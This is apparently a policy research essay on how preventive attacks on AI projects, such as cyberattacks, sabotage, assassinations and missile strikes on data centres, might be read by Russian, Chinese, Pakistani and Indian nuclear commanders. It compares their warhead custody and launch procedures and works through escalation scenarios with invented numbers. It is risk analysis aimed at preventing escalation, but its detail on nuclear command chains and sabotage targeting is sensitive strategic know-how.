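Researchers connected with RAND have also assessed how likely such attacks are. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) listed the variables that push states towards preventive war and applied them to three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same findings.

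This is compatible with Delaney's 42 per cent, because many of the attacks he counts, such as cyberattacks and cut cables, fall well short of war. The second finding is harder to reconcile with MAIM, which mostly imagines a trailing state attacking the leader. If the RAND finding is right, the greater danger is that a state that already has AGI attacks one that is about to catch up. The victim would then have particular reason to fear for its nuclear forces, since its attacker might already have the new weapons everyone had worried about.

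The newsletter Import AI summed up RAND's answer on whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI", and called this a trap for anyone who advises governments. Warning leaders about what AI could do may help them prepare, but it may also make them more willing to attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports a similar effect in an exercise about a race between the United States and China to AGI. Participants' views on the size and duration of a first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but make a crisis less stable. Players in an exercise face none of the consequences, so this is better evidence of how the argument persuades people than of what a president would do.

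Some publications question how much AI would affect strategic stability. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an example of the hype on the subject. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, leaves open whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly give more people access to destructive tools.

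*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because players in a prisoner's dilemma usually learn to cooperate by playing many times. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

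Models like this are very sensitive to assumptions about what the victim might do. Suppose successful sabotage gains the attacker 10 points and a nuclear reply loses it 10,000. A one in a thousand chance of that reply cancels the gain. Nobody can estimate such a small probability with any confidence, so a modeller can conclude that sabotage is worthwhile or that it isn't, using assumptions that look equally reasonable.

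### When an attack on computing looks like an attack on nuclear forces

The victim might also retaliate because it misunderstood the attack. The entanglement that already affects China's dual-purpose DF-26 missiles could extend to AI projects, which need electricity, fibre-optic cables and sometimes satellites, as do early-warning stations and command posts. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so a victim may see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

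He lists six kinds of attack, from least to most severe. The second column below gives ways nuclear commanders might misread each one. These are inferences, because there is hardly any experience to draw on.

| Attack on an AI project | What nuclear commanders might fear |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack on training runs or data centres | The intruder is also inside military networks |
| Anonymous sabotage of cables, power or buildings | Someone is cutting the links to the nuclear forces |
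| Assassination of AI researchers | Military scientists or leaders are next |
| Conventional missile strikes | The missiles carry nuclear warheads, or are heading for a command post |
| Tactical nuclear strikes | More nuclear strikes will follow |
| High-altitude nuclear explosion, whose pulse destroys electronics | The attacker is blinding the radars before a larger strike |

Russian officers were reportedly studying this kind of blinding attack before the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. A high-altitude explosion chosen to spare the people below might therefore match what Russian officers had learned to expect at the start of a nuclear war.

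Physical damage is easier to assess than a cyberattack. Engineers can inspect a severed cable or a burnt-out substation and work out what depended on it. An intruder in a power company's network might plan to shut down a data centre or a radar station, or might not plan to shut anything down, and investigators may need weeks to find out how far the intrusion went. Until they do, an officer who reports that the nuclear network is safe knows only that nobody has found an intrusion there.

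Delaney writes that states can "air-gap" their nuclear command systems, keeping them physically separate from outside networks. That makes malware meant for a data centre less likely to reach them. An air gap does not protect against someone cutting the cable or the power. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview with two researchers on AI and nuclear deterrence, similarly distinguishes command bunkers 700 metres underground, which AI-targeted strikes could not reach, from the more exposed digital networks that connect leaders to the weapons.

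Governments could reduce the danger by choosing carefully where they build. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should favour putting data centres in remote places, away from important military and civilian sites, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. But militaries also look for cheap, empty land for their missiles. China dug its new silo fields in deserts, so a data centre built far from cities could still be very close to nuclear weapons.

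### How much of this rests on real use controls

This debate uses almost nothing that outsiders know about Russian or Chinese use controls. Wildeford and Delaney come closest, listing among their seven features of nuclear deterrence that the weapons are inert and very hard to launch without orders. They apply this to nuclear weapons in general, although the reasons differ by country. A Russian silo missile has its warhead attached and needs codes from the General Staff, whereas most Chinese warheads are probably in storage. They also list a state's ability to see a nuclear attack coming in time to react. That describes the United States much better than Pakistan, whose sensors Khan considered unreliable for this purpose in 2019.

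Delaney's remark about air gaps is the only other detail of this kind in the five essays, which are by Hendrycks and Khoja, by Wildeford and Delaney, by MIRI, by Mazarr, and by Delaney alone. He uses it to argue that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable an entire arsenal. The essays' arguments are based on deterrence theory and concern what each side wants, believes and can credibly threaten. None of the essays discusses who in Moscow would have to agree to a launch, what the preliminary command does or how long China would need to bring out its warheads.

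Theory may be enough to judge whether a threat of sabotage would make a government stop its AI project. It is less useful for the days after an attack, when it matters whether the victim can launch nuclear weapons within minutes or would have to move warheads first, and whether the attacker would notice the movement. MIRI recommends studying how Americans and Chinese differ in strategic culture and tolerance for risk, which would help in judging leaders' intentions but not in answering these questions.

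The choice of target adds to the problem. The essays that describe an attack in detail usually have China attacking the United States, and none of the five has India or Pakistan as the target. Delaney says the same dynamics could apply with the roles reversed. The incentives may well be similar, but the two countries' nuclear forces differ. An American president could launch within minutes, while a Chinese leader would probably have to wait for most of the country's warheads to be taken out of storage.

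## What use controls can tell a forecaster about a response to an AI-related strike

Anyone planning an AI-related strike, or trying to prevent one, needs to estimate how likely the victim is to respond with nuclear weapons. That depends partly on which country is attacked, because the four countries' control systems differ at almost every stage between a leader's decision and a launch.

| | Russia | China | Pakistan | India |
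|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the warheads | Missile crews for silo missiles, the 12th Main Directorate for shorter-range weapons | Mostly Rocket Force depots under the Central Military Commission | The army-run Strategic Plans Division | Two civilian agencies, by older accounts; the crew on any armed submarine patrol |
| Who holds the codes | The General Staff | Unknown, as is whether the warheads have locks | The Division, by Pakistani accounts | Unknown, as is whether the warheads have locks |
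| What must happen before use | Leaders send the preliminary command, then a launch order goes out with unblocking codes | The Commission raises the alert, units fit warheads, and the Commission orders the launch | The National Command Authority decides, and the Division brings out warheads and probably codes | The Political Council authorises use, and custodians and the services put the weapons together |
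| What an outsider might see | Possibly nothing for silo missiles | Convoys, work at silos, submarines leaving port | Convoys, launchers leaving garrisons | Convoys, but very little for missiles in canisters |
| If leaders are cut off | A reserve post may order a launch if Perimeter's conditions are met | No public account | Perhaps standing instructions to commanders | Alternate chains of command that India has not published |
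| Which way it is moving | Official texts now allow launch on warning | Towards faster launch, perhaps with a few mated warheads | More power for the army chief, and weapons at sea | Towards sealed canisters and armed patrols |
| Main evidence | Insiders' accounts of the 1980s and 1990s, and the 2024 doctrine | US reports, satellite images and Chinese military texts, up to 2026 | A retired officer's 2019 account, and laws up to 2026 | A 2003 official statement, a 2012 study and 2026 estimates |

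"Would this country use nuclear weapons?" is really three questions, and each needs different evidence:

- Could anyone use the weapons without a leader's decision?
- How much time, and how much activity that outsiders could see, lies between a decision and a launch?
- Would the leaders decide to use them?

A forecaster can learn a lot from use controls about the risk of unauthorised use and something about the timing of a response, but almost nothing about what leaders would decide, which is probably where most of the risk lies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the chance of authorised nuclear use after some strike at 2 per cent and the chance of unauthorised use at 0.1 per cent. Learning that the victim's locks are twice as good as expected would lower the total from 2.1 to 2.05 per cent, while correcting a modest mistake about the leaders' intentions would change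 it far more.

### Use without a leader's decision

A nuclear launch by a rogue crew would be very unlikely in all four countries on the day of a surprise strike on a data centre. Russian silo crews would lack the codes needed to launch, and most Chinese, Pakistani and Indian crews would lack warheads.

The exceptions are the few units that may hold complete weapons, such as a Chinese or Indian submarine on an armed patrol. Pakistan's Nasr batteries could also hold them later in a crisis. Narang writes that Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier who had a battery and could not reach the National Command Authority would have to judge whether the state was about to fall. He is describing an Indian invasion, and a strike on a data centre would not by itself force any brigadier to make that judgement.

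It is also unclear whose decision counts. In Russia and Pakistan, military leaders may matter as much as the president or prime minister, so a forecaster who studies only the politicians may overlook some of the people who decide.

### Time and visible activity

In Russia the steps from alarm to launch take minutes and consist mostly of messages, so satellites can photograph little of the process. The 2024 doctrine requires Russia to keep part of its nuclear force constantly ready for use. Outsiders might see mobile launchers leaving their garages or submarines leaving port, but missiles in silos can launch without either. The doctrine also allows the president to tell other governments that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons. Such a message might be the clearest warning, at least if Moscow wanted concessions more than surprise.

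The other three countries would generally need longer, though outsiders don't know how much longer. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) quotes Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of Pakistan's National Defence Complex, who said in 2013 that a Pakistani warhead is "assembled only at the eleventh hour" and that its parts are in three or four places. *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture* (Lavoy, 2007) says the warheads and missiles were probably in separate places "but not too far apart", which suggests a shorter delay. Mubarakmand had better access, but he was also reassuring people who worried about theft, and keeping the parts in separate places would make theft harder as well as slowing a launch.

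Even a reliable figure would measure only the time from the start of the work. A government that expected an attack might have started days before, as China did in 1969. Outsiders could also miss the work, since analysts could not confirm that China had loaded its new silos with missiles, and a warhead is much easier to hide.

A delay gives leaders time to find out what happened and hear from foreign governments, but also to organise a larger response. The custody arrangements do not determine how leaders use that time.

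### What the four governments say they would use nuclear weapons for

Public evidence about leaders' decisions consists mainly of past behaviour and official statements. None of the four governments lists an attack on AI among its published conditions for nuclear use, so a forecaster has to work out which existing conditions might apply.

Of the four countries, Russia has published the longest list of conditions for nuclear use. Its 2024 doctrine, in the Russian Foreign Ministry's English version, allows nuclear use against conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. A Russian leader could more easily describe the loss of a major AI project as a critical threat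 to sovereignty than as a threat to the state's existence.

Paragraph 19(c) is more specific and covers "actions by an adversary" against critically important state or military infrastructure if disabling it would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. TASS (2020) listed nearly the same condition in its report on the previous doctrine, so the clause is older than the 2024 revision. "Actions" is broad enough to include a cyberattack, but the target has to matter to nuclear retaliation as well as to the state. A data centre that only trains commercial language models would not qualify, but one that also carries military traffic or shares a power line with a command post might. An attacker would have trouble finding out whether a data centre had such military links.

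Other provisions depend on how the attacker strikes. The clauses on ballistic missiles and on massed aircraft or drones would permit nuclear use even if every weapon was aimed at a data center. A nuclear state would not avoid these clauses by acting through a non-nuclear ally, because Russia treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack.

Russia's doctrine deliberately leaves the scale, time and place of nuclear use uncertain. Ukraine's 2024 raid on the Armavir radar fitted paragraph 19(c) much better than a strike on most data centres would, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

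China's pledge is the simplest. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) commits the country not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", which, taken literally, rules out a nuclear response to any cyber or conventional attack. Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that the government has moved away from the pledge, although they also report the private remarks by Chinese officials about conventional attacks on the country's nuclear forces.

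Kristensen and colleagues also quote a Pentagon assessment that goes further, suggesting that China could consider a nuclear strike after a non-nuclear attack that "approximates the strategic effects of a nuclear strike". Destroying much of China's power grid to stop its AI industry might fit that description, but damaging one data centre would not. They warn, however, that American judgements about Chinese intentions, like this one, can reflect worst-case thinking.

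India's pledge is narrower than China's. In a 2003 statement, the Prime Minister's Office promised to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere, but kept the option of using them after a major biological or chemical attack. A cyber or conventional strike on an Indian AI laboratory would meet neither condition. The pledge might be less dependable if India thought Pakistan was about to use nuclear weapons. Narang suggests that India may be moving towards releasing its weapons earlier so that it could pre-empt a Pakistani strike. Neither India's pledge nor China's would rule out nuclear retaliation against an attacker that destroyed electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, because the attacker would have used nuclear weapons first.

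Pakistan makes no such promise. Khalid Kidwai, the former head of the Strategic Plans Division, said in May 2024 that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy", then repeated it for emphasis. The best-known list of Pakistan's thresholds also comes from him. In January 2002, during the standoff with India, he told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if deterrence failed and India:

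1. conquered a large part of Pakistan's territory;
2. destroyed a large part of its land or air forces;
3. strangled its economy;
4. destabilised it politically or caused large-scale internal subversion.

Pakistani officials later told the physicists that these remarks were "purely academic". Lavoy calls the thresholds credible but almost certainly vague on purpose, so that India could not plan operations just below them. He takes economic strangling to mean mainly a naval blockade, or dams that could dry out or flood Pakistani farmland, and thinks the last two thresholds matter mostly as steps towards a conventional war. An isolated strike on a Pakistani AI project would cross none of the four thresholds. An attack that shut down the national grid for weeks might come closer to the economic one, although Kidwai was talking about India and did not mention computer networks.

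Pakistani writers have since argued over what the fighting of May 2025 showed about these thresholds. Kazmi (2026), in *Denying Space for War in South Asia*, writes that nuclear deterrence "worked fully" and kept the crisis away from the thresholds. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, says it prevented full-scale war but left dangerous space for limited conventional exchanges. Both are defending Pakistan's deterrent, so they have a reason to say it succeeded. But their accounts imply that Indian missiles can hit Pakistani air bases without crossing the nuclear threshold, so it is hard to believe that damage to one data centre would cross it.

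A government that decides against using nuclear weapons can still retaliate in other ways, such as cyberattacks or conventional missile strikes. Nuclear use controls do not restrict these responses, which require no unblocking codes. The most likely responses to an AI-related strike are non-nuclear, so a forecaster cannot predict them by studying nuclear locks and custody.

### Why strong controls do not make a strike safe

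An attacker could still reason that a strike is safe because the victim's controls on nuclear use are strong. That reasoning depends on four premises.

Predicting a response from use controls assumes that the attacker knows what the controls are. Outsiders can't establish whether Chinese or Indian warheads have locks. Kristensen and colleagues have less confidence in their estimates for Pakistan than in those for most other nuclear states, because they have so little official information to check them against. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but American forecasts of China's arsenal have been badly wrong before.

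Descriptions of the controls must also be current. Much of what outsiders know about Russia's controls describes the Soviet system. An attacker relying on a 2019 description of Pakistan's controls would not know about the strategic commander, who might now be in the middle of the chain of command.

Many of the controls would survive an attack on an AI project. A warhead in a depot is no easier to fire after a data centre loses power, and a coded lock stays locked. Arrangements that depend on contact with the leadership are more fragile. If a cyberattack on a power or telephone network also cut off the leaders, Russia's reserve command post (Perimeter), India's alternate chains of command or any standing instructions in Pakistan could become relevant. Perimeter's published conditions would still require nuclear explosions. Nobody has published the conditions for the Indian or Pakistani arrangements.

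The last premise is that the victim will not release the controls early because of the attack, and here the countries differ most. Narang expects Pakistan to loosen control early in a crisis, either because of an invasion or because repeated conventional "(or cyber or other)" attacks make it fear for its command network. A Pakistani officer who discovered an intruder in a military network would therefore have a reason to release weapons sooner, even if the intruder was only looking for AI models. In 2019, before China began building its new silo fields, Narang thought China would wait until very late and give missile units the ability to fire only when it sent the launch order. Russia's equivalent step is the preliminary command, which leaders might send in response to an unclear alarm.

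Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that an unauthorised launch was unlikely. The victim's leaders could still order a launch, and strong controls are supposed to let that order through.

### Moving warheads to protect them

Separate storage can also make a crisis more dangerous. A government that keeps its warheads in a few depots may worry that the depots will be attacked next, especially if the attacker has just shown that it can hit sites deep inside the country. The obvious precaution is to move the warheads, but a state preparing to use them would also have to move them first, and satellite images of a convoy would not show which of the two was happening.

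Pakistan's history suggests that the fear of a strike can be enough to prompt a missile deployment. According to Lavoy, Pakistan repeatedly feared from the late 1970s onwards that India, Israel or the United States would launch a preventive strike on its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. On 27 May 1998, the day before Pakistan's first nuclear tests, its military reported an unidentified F-16 in Pakistani airspace. India had no F-16s, so Pakistani authorities suspected Israel. Pakistan deployed its Ghauri missiles the same day, and no attack came.

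After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Pakistan reportedly dispersed its nuclear weapons. President Musharraf wrote in his memoir that he had feared the United States might use an invasion to destroy them. The weapons had already moved when the standoff with India began that December, but Lavoy found no reports that Pakistan mated them to missiles or aircraft. Anyone who saw only the movements could have concluded that Pakistan was preparing for nuclear war, but it seems to have been hiding the weapons from the United States, which it had just agreed to help.

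A forecaster can work out how much a sighting should change an estimate. The following numbers are invented, because nobody has the data for real ones. Suppose that in 2 per cent of crises after a strike on a state with de-mated weapons, the state is preparing to use nuclear weapons first. Suppose also that foreign intelligence sees warheads moving in 95 per cent of those crises, and in 60 per cent of the rest, where the state is only protecting its weapons. In 10,000 such crises:

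| | Preparing for first use | Not preparing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement seen | 190 | 5,880 | 6,070 |
| No movement seen | 10 | 3,920 | 3,930 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The state is preparing for first use in 190 of the 6,070 crises with movement, so seeing movement raises the estimated probability of such preparation from 2 per cent to about 3.1 per cent. An attacker that bombed the convoys in response would be wrong in about 97 of 100 cases, and might provoke the nuclear use it was trying to prevent.

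The sighting is such weak evidence because states in these crises often move warheads without preparing to use them. Suppose that in an ordinary month, with no attack, a state that is not preparing to use its warheads moves them only 5 per cent of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, seeing movement would raise the estimated probability that the state is preparing to use them from 2 per cent to about 28 per cent. A strike gives the victim a good defensive reason to move warheads, so the movements become much less informative just when the attacker most wants to interpret them.

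The fitting of warheads to missiles might distinguish the two cases better, because a state protecting its warheads has less need to do it. If foreign intelligence saw warheads being fitted in 80 per cent of the crises with preparation for first use and 10 per cent of the others, that sign alone would raise the estimate from 2 to about 14 per cent. But crews can do this work in tunnels or closed buildings, and India's canisters would hide whether anyone had done it, so not seeing it would be weak reassurance.

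An American official who saw Chinese warhead convoys after a strike would probably react less calmly than this arithmetic suggests. A 3 per cent chance of nuclear attack is frightening, and the official could not check the initial 2 per cent estimate. But the attacker can prepare by deciding before the strike, while there is time to think, what it would do if the warheads moved.

### The same strike in Russia and in China

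Suppose a rival fires a dozen conventional ballistic missiles at one large data centre, in peacetime and without warning. In Russia, the most dangerous period would be the first 15 minutes. The leaders would join their conference call without knowing whether the warheads were nuclear. They might send the preliminary command, and the attacker would probably not detect it.

The forecast then depends on whether Podvig's or Blair's account of Russia's procedure is right. In Podvig's account, the missiles would land, nobody would detect a nuclear explosion, and the leaders could turn to other ways of retaliating. If Blair was right about launch on warning, they might have to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles landed. That decision could be harder if the data centre was near Moscow, because the missiles would also be heading towards the leaders and several of the General Staff's command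 posts, and the attack might look like an attempt to kill the people deciding how to respond.

In China those first minutes would probably be less dangerous, because most of its missiles would have no warheads fitted. The risk would grow over the following hours and days. The Central Military Commission might raise the alert level and bring warheads out of the depots, either to prepare a response or to protect them from another strike. The attacker would see at least some of this and have to interpret it. If China keeps a few missiles armed and ready, it would face much the same choice as Russia between launching them and waiting.

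The location of a strike would add to the confusion in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China that has both large data centres and nuclear missile silos. The Yulin silo field, near Hanggin Banner and west of Ordos, has 90 silos spread over about 830 square kilometres. Inner Mongolia is more than 2,000 kilometres long, so a data centre there could be right beside the silos or very far away.

A gap of a few hundred kilometres between a data centre and the nearest silos would not help Chinese officers much in working out which was the target. A missile travelling at 5 kilometres a second would cover 200 kilometres in 40 seconds. Satellites would detect the launch but could not identify the target. Radars could estimate where each missile would land, but a missile that could manoeuvre late in its flight might still hit either site. Officers would have to tell Beijing that missiles were approaching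 a region with 90 silos before they could say whether the silos were the target.

The attacker's choice of weapon could make this worse. Kristensen and colleagues note that China's new silo fields are too far inland for American conventional cruise missiles to reach. The same would presumably be true of a data centre near them, so the United States would have to use longer-range missiles or send bombers deep into China. Either would look more like the start of a nuclear attack than a cruise missile fired at a building on the coast would.

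The silos would also make China's actions after the strike harder for the attacker to interpret. The Yulin field has no known underground complex or rail transfer facility, so if its missiles do not already have warheads, crews would probably have to bring the warheads the last part of the way by road. An attacker checking satellite images for damage to the data centre might then see convoys heading for the silos. The convoys could be a response to the strike, or a precaution ordered by officers who thought the silos were the strike's real target.

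The attacker might also hit the wrong target. Kimball (2026) warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear infrastructure and prompt nuclear retaliation. He writes that India launched such an attack in 2025, though Pakistan's response was conventional. In western Inner Mongolia, a targeting system might mistake a silo's fenced support buildings for part of a data centre. A strike intended for computing could then become a strike on China's nuclear forces, the case in which the no-first-use pledge is least certain.

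A cyberattack would not appear on radar, as approaching missiles would. But if the data centre and the silo field drew power from the same regional grid, cutting the data centre's power could also cut the silos' power. The silos presumably have backup generators, so their missiles might be unaffected, but their officers would still have to explain to Beijing why a nuclear missile base had lost grid power during an attack.
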